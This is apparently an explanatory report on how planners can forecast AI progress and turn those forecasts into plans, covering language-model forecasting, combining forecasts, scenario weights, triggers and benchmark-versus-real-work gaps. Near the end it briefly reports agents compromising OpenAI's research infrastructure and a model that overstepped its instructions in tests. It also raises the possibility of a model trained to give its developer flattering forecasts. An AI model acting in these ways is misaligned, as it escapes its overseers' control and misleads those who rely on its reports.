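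GPT-5.4 also predicted advances nine and a half months too late on average, and GPT-4o three years too late. Part of this lateness comes from the test's design, which included only advances that had already happened. If half of a set of similar advances arrive in 2026 and half in 2029, a forecaster who sensibly predicts mid-2027 for all of them will look late, because the test contains only the ones from 2026. The yes-or-no questions are also unusually hard, since the "no" cases are altered versions of real findings. The models tested are older than the systems that won the September Cup, and those systems do extensive research before they answer. The study is still good evidence against using an off-the-shelf model to predict when scientific breakthroughs will happen.

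Planners often need conditional forecasts, such as how fast AI would progress if chip exports stopped. About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article thought AIs still trailed superforecasters on conditional questions.

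### When the model already knows the answer

Backtesting a language model is harder than backtesting a trend line, because the planner can't cut off the model's training data at the forecast date. If she asks a model trained in 2026 to forecast 2025, it may reproduce outcomes from its training data. Instructing it to ignore that data doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between forecasts made under such an instruction and forecasts made without any knowledge of the outcome. Web searches can also reveal the outcome, because an old article may contain a later update or the search engine may have its date wrong.

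Some developers test their bots by rerunning past questions with snapshots of old data, which the Hindustan Times describes as wiping the bot's memory. A snapshot limits what the bot can look up, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so the planner should backtest only on questions that resolved after the model's training data ends. Better still, she can have the model answer open questions now, save the dated answers, and score them once the questions resolve.

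Using AI to forecast AI is partly circular. A language model was probably trained on METR's charts and the AI Futures Project's updates, so its forecast may repeat them while appearing to be new. Its track record also covers only one version of the model. If AI improves as fast as the model predicts, the planner will soon replace it with a successor that has no record. A developer could also train a model, deliberately or not, to produce optimistic forecasts of the developer's own progress.

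*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested language models on a small version of this task, predicting how scores would develop over individual AI runs. A skill score of 0 means a model did no better than repeating the last value. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.11 and Claude Opus 5 scored −0.05, both with intervals that include zero. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the run's configuration raised its error by 21%. The models also predicted further gains for runs that had stopped improving.

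In CUSP the models predicted that advances would come later than they did, while here they predicted gains that didn't happen. The planner therefore can't correct the models' forecasts of AI progress by always adjusting them in the same direction.

### Combining the forecasts

The planner can now combine forecasts from her trend, the expert panel and one or more language models. She should get a probability for the same event from each, such as AI completing 2,000-hour tasks before 2028, and average them. To cover a range of dates, she can average the probabilities for each year. Unlike averaging dates, this works even when a source gives some chance that the milestone never arrives.

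Combining forecasts usually makes them more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, although it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. The combined forecasts of 12 language models did about as well as those of a crowd of 925 people in another tournament. Among the winning bot makers in a Metaculus contest in autumn 2025, 86% combined several forecasts.

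A short record is a poor guide to which source should get more weight. Suppose source A's errors have a standard deviation of 1, source B's have 1.25, and the two are independent. The best possible weights, 61% on A and 39% on B, give a combined error of 0.78, while equal weights give 0.80. In this example, the planner can therefore reduce the error by at most about 2% by moving away from equal weights.

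To find the best weights, she has to estimate both error sizes from past results. With five resolved forecasts from each source, her estimated weight on A will fall between 31% and 84% in eight cases out of ten. The combined error would then typically be about 0.84, worse than with equal weights. She needs around 20 resolved forecasts to match the accuracy of equal weights, which would take five years at four leading models a year. Until then, equal weights are a sensible default, as long as no source is obviously much worse than the others.

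Both calculations assume independent errors, which real sources rarely have. Pimpale and colleagues' model and the survey median were both too high on SWE-bench Verified, by 6 and 7 points, and both too low on Cybench, by 16 and 20, so averaging them would have removed almost none of the error. Language models can also copy other sources. On ForecastBench, leading models of 2024 had a Brier score of 0.122 on market questions when they saw the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they didn't. If the planner shows a model the expert forecast and then averages the two forecasts, she counts the experts twice.

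She can reduce this problem by grouping the sources that share data. Suppose five sources give these probabilities for a milestone before 2028:

| Source | Probability | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Her trend | 20% | METR's time horizons |
| A timeline model | 35% | METR's time horizons |
| A language model that has read both | 30% | METR's time horizons |
| An expert panel | 5% | Mixed |
| A revenue model | 15% | Company accounts |

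A plain average of the five sources gives 21%, with three fifths of the weight on METR's tasks. If she first averages the three METR-based sources and then averages the result with the other two, she gets 16%. A mistake in METR's data would then affect a third of the forecast instead of most of it, though 16% isn't necessarily closer to the truth. She should also ask the language model for its forecast before showing it anyone else's.

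Bot makers often improve the combined probability with Platt scaling, a correction curve fitted to earlier results. In Metaculus's analysis, it lowered the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The planner would need many resolved questions about AI to fit her own curve. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to compare the influential models with outcomes as the outcomes become known, which would gradually build a record of resolved questions.

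### Skill at six months and at five years

Suppose one forecaster believes that the time horizon doubles every 107 days and another believes it doubles every 161 days, the two ends of METR's January interval. After six months their forecasts differ by about 0.6 doublings, which is roughly the error in one measurement, so a single result is little help in deciding which is right. After five years they differ by 5.7 doublings, or a factor of more than 50. Both forecasters could therefore score well on six-month forecasts while one of them is far off about 2031.

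The growth rate may also change over five years for reasons that don't show up in six-month results, such as a chip shortage or a new training method. A planner who has forecast time horizons well may still have chosen the wrong one for an Automated Coder.

The surveys found no sign that short-run accuracy identifies the people with the best long-run views. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Superforecasters' known advantage covers less than a year. In 2015, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60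 days ahead.

Directly testing how accurate forecasts are five years ahead would take decades. METR's series starts with a model from 2019, so it contains only one non-overlapping five-year period. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

In the meantime, the planner should keep separate scores for forecasts three, six and twelve months ahead, and label longer forecasts as untested. She can also write down what each five-year forecast implies for the next two years. If her date for 2,000-hour tasks is February 2029, the trend behind it implies a time horizon of about 250 hours in December 2027. A result far below that would be evidence against the 2029 date more than a year in advance.

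## Feeding the forecasts into scenarios and plans

A planner has to spend money and hire people before she can score her long-range forecasts. She can give each scenario a probability, revise it as results arrive, and use it to decide how much to commit to preparing for each one. Or she can leave out the probabilities and look for a plan that gives acceptable results in every scenario. The second approach suits a planner who doesn't trust her long-range probabilities, but she still has to choose the scenarios, and her plan can fail in one she didn't include.

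### The OECD's four classes of progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four classes of progress that work for either purpose.

| Class | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, not always reliably | Prompt in detail, supply context, check the results |
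| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks of hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take a person up to a month | Set the direction and the limits |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, and revise its own plans | Much physical work, where most robots still lag |

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends. They couldn't rule out any of the four classes on this evidence, and they gave none a probability. Their information ends in October 2025, and in their stalling class, AI stays close to its level at that time. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen from 150 to 167, so the planner should now read "stalling" as a plateau that begins today or later.

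Other organisations divide the future differently. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios in three groups, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, with no separate group for a stall. Scenarios within a group differ in matters such as adoption, jobs and cooperation between countries. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also has five scenarios, ranging from a new AI winter (a long period of little progress) to an intelligence explosion. Both organisations intend their scenarios for the second use. In its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the UK government says its scenarios should help officials find a course of action that withstands a range of conditions.

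### Updating the weights

The planner can still put her own probabilities on the OECD's classes. The following example is invented. She first decides how fast the index would rise in each class, because Hobbs and colleagues define the classes by what AI can do in 2030 and not by points per year. She gives each class a normal distribution with a central gain m and a standard deviation s, and starts with equal weights. The index then gains 16 points in a year, close to its recent pace. She revises each weight with Bayes' rule:

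new weight ∝ old weight × (1/s) × exp(−(16 − m)² / 2s²)

| Class | Yearly gain (m ± s) | Starting weight | After a 16-point year | For the next year, if classes can switch | For four years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 2 ± 3 | 25% | about 0% | 3% | 11% |
| Slows | 8 ± 4 | 25% | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| Continues | 15 ± 4 | 25% | 73% | 67% | 52% |
| Accelerates | 25 ± 6 | 25% | 16% | 18% | 20% |

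A gain of 16 points is almost five standard deviations above what she expected from a stall, so the probability of that class falls almost to zero. But this calculation assumes that progress stays in one class forever, and evidence that it hasn't stalled so far doesn't rule out a later stall. In the last two columns, she allows a 10% chance each year that progress switches to another class, split equally among the other three. The probability of a stall then rises to 3% for the next year and 11% for four years ahead.

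This allowance matters most if the next year is bad. If the index gains only 3 points, the weight on stalling jumps from 3% to 40% with switching. Without switching, it stays below 0.1% because the first year had nearly ruled out stalling, and the software would classify the bad year as slow progress instead. The planner has to choose the 10% by judgement. She might also reasonably decide that steady progress is more likely to slow than to stop, and give slowing more of the 10%.

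### Plans that hold up in every class

Suppose the planner works for an agency that tests AI models and has to choose between three plans. The costs below, also invented, combine the agency's spending with the damage from dangerous models it fails to catch, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 60 | 200 | 77 | 140 |
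| Small team now, expand later | 10 | 15 | 35 | 90 | 42 | 30 |
| Full programme now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 52 | 50 |

The average uses the next year's weights of 3%, 12%, 67% and 18%. A plan's regret in a class is its cost there minus that of the cheapest plan. The last column gives each plan's largest regret in any class, without using probabilities. The small team does best on both measures, but waiting is cheapest if progress stalls and the full programme is cheapest if progress accelerates.

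The table also implies that if stalling and slowing keep their combined weight of 15%, the full programme has the lower average cost only when the weight on accelerating exceeds about 40%. She therefore doesn't need to settle whether that weight is 12% or 25%, and she can use 40% as a threshold for reviewing the plan.

Choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case regret also has a weakness, because one extreme entry can decide the result. If someone multiplies all the costs under accelerating progress by ten, the full programme has the smallest worst-case regret, no matter how unlikely acceleration is. Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem in the common argument that it is better to prepare too early than too late, which, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending on precautions. They add that the harm from acting too early is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the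 research that a bad rule discouraged. They favour spending that is useful on any timeline, such as building technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems, over measures that make sense only if AI arrives early or late.

### Grading a written scenario

A scenario can also be a detailed story, which people can later compare with events. AI 2027, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company that automates its coding early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between detail and plausibility. Vague statements are more likely to come true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine. A story with ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, has about an 11% chance of being right on all ten.

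The forecasters check whether events are roughly following the scenario, estimate how fast, and speed up or slow down the rest of it to match. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule. For example, AI 2027 had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, so it met that milestone at about a third of the predicted pace.

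These are some of the results in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from February.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon | A rising curve | 1.04 times the pace of the model's central curve |
| Leading company's head start over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

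Progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of AI 2027's pace, though this figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and the group didn't want it to dominate the result.

The forecasters then used the pace to estimate new dates for the events of AI 2027's final year. The scenario places these events 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expected training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. When they adjusted for this with the AI Futures Model, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

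In August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The February and August grades aren't directly comparable, because for August the group dropped its oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. That change may explain part of the apparent speed-up since February.

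Some of AI 2027's misses were unrelated to speed. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group has heard of no such merger and thinks it probably would have. The scenario's leading company also has much better security than the group thinks Anthropic or OpenAI has. The largest error concerned how much the public cares about AI. The survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though the group believes that AI has become much more prominent and that the survey may have been a poor measure.

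A single speed also fits some of the technical predictions badly. In February the grade for AI's speed-up of software research was only 17%. One of the graders wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts that the low grade mostly reflected a revised estimate of the level of the speed-up, not of how fast it was growing. Suppose a scenario starts with AI making research 1.3 times as fast and predicts 1.5 a year later. A new study then shows that the starting value was really 1.1, and the year ends at 1.3. The gain of 0.2 matches the prediction, but progress measured from the original 1.3 is zero. Something like this happened when the AI Futures Project learned from a METR study that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high.

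The time horizon's pace of 1.04 falls to 0.66 when compared with the curve that the group first published, which contained a graphing error. The correct curve gets steeper and reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's May figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than five doublings short of that. The time horizon was on schedule in February but could therefore end the year far behind.

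Scenario writers have a stake in how their scenario is graded, so outside checks are useful. The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the mid-2025 predictions more favorably and estimated that progress was only about a month behind. The planner should track the pace of benchmarks, revenue, research speed-up and politics separately. If benchmark scores improve at 80% of the predicted pace and the political events never happen, she should delay the technical part of her scenario and rewrite the political part.

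### What a trigger needs

A trigger connects a scenario to a decision. It needs five parts, shown here for the testing agency with invented numbers.

| Part | The agency's trigger |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Threshold | 175 points |
| Confirmation rule | A second model, from another company, also reaches 175 within three months |
| Named decision | The agency's director approves the full testing programme |
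| Lead time | Nine months to hire staff and build the tests |

The planner works backwards to set the threshold. She thinks the small team can cope until models reach about 190 points. Confirmation takes up to three months and building the programme another nine, so she has to start a year before then. At 15 points a year, that puts the threshold at 175.

The confirmation rule makes her wait three months, but it protects her against a lucky score. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, a model whose true level is 173 will score 175 or higher about 16% of the time. Two such models will both do so less than 3% of the time if their errors are independent, and somewhat more often if the models share flawed tests.

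Sarma and colleagues recommend clear triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or the substantial automation of more than 50% of AI research. Neither example includes a rule for confirming that it has been met, and it's already hard to say whether either has. If AI can handle easy-to-check coding tasks 20 times as long as METR's, as Redwood Research estimates, Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours on METR's tasks would correspond to six working weeks. Kwa's equation, applied to METR's study of Anthropic, gives a range of 53% to 93% for the share of research tasks that AI does, but no one has measured that share directly. A planner who adopted either trigger as written could spend months arguing over whether it had been met.

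Sarma and colleagues also advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and none of these events alone changed policy dramatically. They conclude from this that people can't specify the right response far in advance, and that indicators are best used to structure regular assessments. The same history could also support trip wires, since a threshold is easy to ignore when nobody has committed to act on it. A reasonable compromise is to make minor steps automatic, such as a review within 30 days, and leave major ones to a named person who must explain in writing any decision not to act.

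The right indicator also depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on capabilities that AI systems demonstrate before release, and would base help for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages. Governments would still have to set up that help years ahead, because retraining schemes and benefit systems take so long to build. Sarma and colleagues would continue support for research whatever the forecasts show. These recommendations are their judgements from existing work, and they tested none of the triggers. They also had to correct invented citations and overstated claims in the text that language models had drafted.

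### Adaptive pathways

One trigger covers only one decision, and a plan to 2030 needs several in sequence. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for this from water planning, designed for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities. A planner sets a long-term vision, commits to a few short-term actions, and sets up a framework for choosing the later ones.

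The central idea of *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, by Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), is that every action has an adaptation tipping point, where conditions have changed so much that the action no longer meets its goals. For example, a dike might protect a town until the sea has risen by half a metre. That limit is the same in every climate scenario, and only the time at which the sea reaches it differs. The planner draws the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, on which each tipping point is a station where she has to change lines. She also chooses signals to monitor so that she knows when to prepare for the next action.

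The 2013 paper applies the method to water management in the Rhine delta and concludes that the results are good enough to justify further testing and use. The agency's plan can follow the same pattern. The next table starts from 167 points in September 2026 and uses the central gains from the earlier example. It assumes the full programme remains adequate up to 210 points.

| Action | Works until | If progress slows | If it continues | If it accelerates |
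|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | 190 points | Mid-2029 | Spring 2028 | August 2027 |
| Full programme | 210 points | Early 2032 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2028 |

If progress stalls, the small team lasts until 2038. The planner can also use the table to check her trigger. With a threshold of 175, the full programme is ready just in time if progress continues, about ten months early if it slows, and five months late if it accelerates. Lowering the threshold would probably make her build the programme too early. It's better to add a second trigger on the growth rate, and start building at once if the weight on the accelerating scenario passes 40%.

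The programme may last little more than a year before models become too capable for it, so she should already be planning what comes next. For example, she might place testers inside the companies, but the agreements this requires take time to negotiate. An early action can also rule out a later one: if the agency spends its whole budget on tests for today's models, it may have nothing left to pay for access to unreleased ones.

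Sea level changes over decades, and engineers can measure it the same way throughout. A capability index, by contrast, can change when new scores come in, and benchmarks may stop working before models reach the threshold. Each AI trigger therefore also needs a replacement indicator, chosen in advance.

### Watching often and reversing seldom

Sarma and colleagues want officials to monitor AI continuously if very capable systems could arrive within a few years. At a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon grows about sevenfold between one annual report and the next. Sarma and colleagues expect monitoring to look more like quantitative finance, in which analysts combine many models and fast-changing signals and adjust the results by hand. AI companies hold some of the best signals, such as the share of their code and experiments that AI agents produce. The researchers want the companies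 to start recording these signals in standard formats now, so that they could share them with regulators later.

Frequent monitoring makes planning harder because the forecasts move so much. In the earlier example, a yearly gain of 20 points instead of 16 would have raised the weight on the accelerating scenario from 16% to 50%. Four points is one standard deviation in the steady-progress scenario, and one strong release could add that much. Releases also come in clusters, as when four companies each released a major model between 17 November and 11 December 2025.

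If the agency uses the same threshold for acting and for standing down, it may keep reversing its decision. Suppose the weight on accelerating is 35%, 43%, 37%, 44% and 36% at five successive reviews. With a single threshold of 40%, the agency approves the full programme, cancels it, approves it again and cancels it again. If it instead approves the programme at 40% but stands down only below 20%, it approves the programme once and keeps it.

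Leading forecasters have changed direction too. During 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date for very capable AI from about 2027 to about 2030, as Sarma and colleagues note, and in 2026 he brought his forecast for the Automated Coder forward twice. An agency that adjusted its staffing to each forecast would have hired specialists, dismissed them and then tried to rehire them. Sarma and colleagues warn that stopping and restarting research and infrastructure programmes is costly.

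The gap between the two thresholds should be wider when the indicator is noisy or a reversal is expensive. One threshold is enough for a measure that takes little effort, such as reading more of the companies' safety reports. The agency should also confirm that conditions have changed before standing down, for example by requiring two reviews in a row below 20%, each with new test results. Otherwise it might relax only because nobody had been able to measure the latest models. For some security measures, a lower forecast of future growth isn't a good reason to stand down, because the dangerous ability already exists.

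### Asking what a decision would change

A forecast that an event has a 20% chance is little help to an official who wants to know whether her decision would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how the forecast dates would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy.

The answers are easy to misread. Suppose a government is considering tighter limits on chip exports, which would reduce the chance of reaching a milestone before 2029 by ten percentage points whether progress is fast or slow. Fast and slow progress are equally likely, and governments tend to tighten limits when progress looks fast.

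| | Chance of tightening | Milestone if they tighten | Milestone if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Slow progress | 20% | 10% | 20% |

A well-calibrated forecaster could give the milestone a 42% chance if governments tighten limits on AI and a 28% chance if they don't. The first forecast is higher because tightening is a sign that progress is fast. The two forecasts therefore cover circumstances that differ in more than policy, and the gap between them doesn't show that the limits speed AI up.

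The planner can avoid much of this by specifying the circumstances in the question. She can ask for the chance of the milestone if the index stands at 175 points in March 2027 and the government then tightens, and ask again for the chance if the index is the same but the government doesn't tighten. The best version of the question would ask forecasters to assume that the government chooses by lottery, so that its choice carries no information about progress.

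## How relying on a trend can mislead strategy

A planner can forecast benchmark scores accurately and still make a bad plan. The scores may rise much faster than AI's usefulness in the work she is planning for. The conditions that produced the trend may change, sometimes because people reacted to a forecast. And if she revises her plan after every update, the revisions may do more harm than good.

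### When real work lags behind benchmarks

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how AI agents do at real research, and in September it described how it collected them. It took tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents, grouped them by the estimated time a person would need, and had an AI system judge whether the agent succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

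According to OpenAI's November update, agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 23% and 13% in March. These averages hide large differences between types of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference, the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A planner who watched only the index would see smooth progress and miss how often agents fail at inference tasks.

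*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI is automating some parts of the work, but humans remain involved.

Naam used both companies' data to estimate the longest task an agent can complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He then calculated what benchmarks would predict, using a rule of thumb that this time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index. The predictions were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his estimate, and six hours for Google, 41 times his estimate. The original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

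### Is Naam's comparison fair?

The human times used by METR and OpenAI probably aren't comparable. METR's testers don't know the project, while an OpenAI researcher knows the company's code and may be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes a researcher 16 minutes might then take one of METR's testers 160 minutes. This difference alone could shrink the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. But OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, so the right correction could be anything from none to a factor of ten.

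The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate. METR's May figure for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%, is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's researchers were probably using stronger models by October, so the gap is likely larger. It would be 33 times only if Naam's rule of thumb holds for models newer than those it was based on.

METR and OpenAI also judge success differently. METR mostly uses tasks that a program can score, while OpenAI uses an AI judge to decide whether an agent met a researcher's request, which may have been vague. Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also shift the result. If agents succeed at 37 of 100 tasks, fail at 43 and have unclear outcomes on 20, the reported success rate is 46% (37 of 80), but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

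OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of Naam's result. The next table is based on task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range, with METR's logistic curve drawn through the two points for each month.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

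The October time horizon at 80% reliability agrees with Naam's figure, and its slow growth supports his claim that progress at this reliability is well behind METR's trend. At 50%, however, the time horizon grew almost as fast as the planner's 131-day trend. The 80% values are much less certain because they lie far below the task lengths in the data. If a tenth of the requests were impossible for anyone, the October value at 80% would be 26 minutes instead of 16.

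For the planner's 2,000-hour milestone, the 50% row gives a date in late 2030, almost two years after her benchmark forecast, and the 80% row gives about 2046. She shouldn't believe either date, since each relies on two months of data from one company. But the gap between them means she has to decide how reliable the AI must be before she can say how far real work lags behind the benchmark.

Changes in what people ask for also make the growth rates doubtful. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that users gave its coding tool, Codex, longer and harder tasks as it improved, and that by May 2026 more than 70% of users had asked for something that would take a person over an hour. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person corrects for longer requests but not for harder ones of the same length, so the data could understate progress.

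A trend can also overstate progress. OpenAI warned that part of its agents' improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. Suppose researchers give agents only monitoring tasks, with a 79% success rate, and inference code tasks, with a 25% success rate. If monitoring rises from a quarter to half of the tasks, overall success rises from 39% to 52% without any improvement in the AI.

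The forecasters had conceded part of Naam's argument before he made it. He notes that METR understood the gap between its testers and specialists, and that the AI 2027 forecasters had said benchmark times might differ greatly from real ones. By August the AI Futures Project also preferred coding uplift to time horizons. Another possible reply is that a constant gap only delays the forecast. Even a 33-fold gap would delay it by five doublings, or about 22 months at the planner's rate. This reply fails if the gap keeps growing, as Naam says it does, but one company's data from March to October isn't enough to settle whether he is right.

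Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks about half the time. Its main answer was that time horizons are specific to the kind of work measured, and METR measured mostly software work.

An AI agent with a short time horizon can still be useful, because even one that often fails can save time if someone can check its work quickly. In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. These answers are hypothetical and come from people who build the product, but they suggest that a planner interested in productivity should measure it directly.

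Treating activity as output can also mislead a planner. In September, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output. However, agents that run all night and fail add to the running time but produce nothing.

A benchmark trend may be misleading if scores keep rising while success on a fixed set of real tasks stays flat, or while people have to step in as often as before. To check for this, the testing agency from the previous section could save 50 tasks from its own work, time its staff on them, agree in advance what counts as success, and run the same tasks on each new AI model. With 50 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the agency would notice a jump of 20 points but not one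 of five.

### Limits on compute, power and data

A trend in capability usually depends on inputs that are also growing exponentially. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, while chips do 1.4 times as much calculation per watt and per dollar each year. If training runs don't get longer, their power use and cost will both almost triple every year. A run that uses 100 megawatts and costs $1 billion today would, in four years, need about 6,700 megawatts, roughly the output of six or seven large nuclear reactors, and cost about $67 billion. Companies would probably run into a limit on power or money before then.

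Past capability data do not show such a limit, because they cover models from years when compute was still growing. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that the doubling time would become nearly twice as long if training compute stopped growing. If growth stopped at the end of 2027, the planner's forecast date for 2,000-hour tasks would move from February 2029 to about February 2030, but the trend would look normal until at least 2028.

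People disagree about whether a shortage of data will limit AI progress. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that for most tasks, developers already have as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime, but lack algorithms as good as the brain's. On this view, better algorithms could make up for a shortage of data, but nobody can say when researchers will find them. Automation can also change which resource limits progress. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and says that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

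Sarma and colleagues consider trends in compute and investment more robust signals than any specific date for advanced AI. The planner should therefore track chip orders, power contracts and data-centre construction alongside capability. If these inputs start growing more slowly, she should lower the rate of capability growth she forecasts for later years, without waiting for a model to fall short of the forecast. She should also keep a forecast in which compute stops growing, and check that her plan would still work in that case.

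### When developers slow down on purpose

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the system it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August it further restricted work on GPT-6 Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

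OpenAI's figures suggest that a pause on one model can leave total activity almost unchanged. In the week after 7 August, computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the computing, and that the total fell by only around 2%. OpenAI concluded that researchers move computing to other work when they can't use it on a restricted model. A planner who treats a pause as a complete stop will therefore overestimate the delay, though work on older models may not bring the next frontier model any closer.

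A two-week pause is also too short to show up in a capability trend. At a doubling time of 131 days, it delays growth by about a tenth of a doubling, while a single measurement has an error of about half a doubling. The planner should learn about pauses from company announcements rather than infer them from scores.

Cancelled releases can distort a public trend for longer. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro after planning to release it in June. OpenAI stopped the release of a version of Astra at the last minute because the model had overstepped its instructions in tests. Both companies could still use what they had learned from these models, but outsiders had no new public scores to add to their data.

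Since August, the AI Futures Project has based its dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters consider this more informative than estimating how likely governments or companies are to slow it down. Anyone who uses the dates therefore has to estimate the likelihood of a slowdown separately.

Suppose a forecast gives an Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. A planner thinks there is a 30% chance of a major slowdown, which would cut the probability to 15%. Her unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 40%. If she uses 50% instead, she may hire people and buy equipment too early.

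She also misses scenarios in which the slowdown itself creates work. During an international pause, a testing agency might have to inspect data centres or decide when companies may resume training. If she reads the 50% as a plain forecast, she may think it already accounts for slowdowns and never plan for one.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score. Suppose a forecast says an Automated Coder will arrive by 2029 if governments don't pause AI development. If they impose a pause in 2027 and no Automated Coder arrives by 2029, the forecast wasn't wrong, because its condition failed. The planner should remove it from the main score and record why. But governments are more likely to impose a pause when AI is improving quickly, so the forecasts that remain will come disproportionately from periods of slow progress. The planner should write the condition next to every forecast date, along with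 her own probability that it will hold.

### How people react to a forecast

A forecast of AI progress, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts. If investors believe that AI will soon automate coding, they may invest more in AI companies, which could make it happen sooner. If a government believes the same forecast, it may restrict AI training and delay the automation.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. Here the distribution of the data, D(θ), depends on the model θ that people have put into use. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model again:

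θ* minimises the expected error on data from D(θ*)

They proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if people react weakly enough, given certain conditions on how the error is measured.

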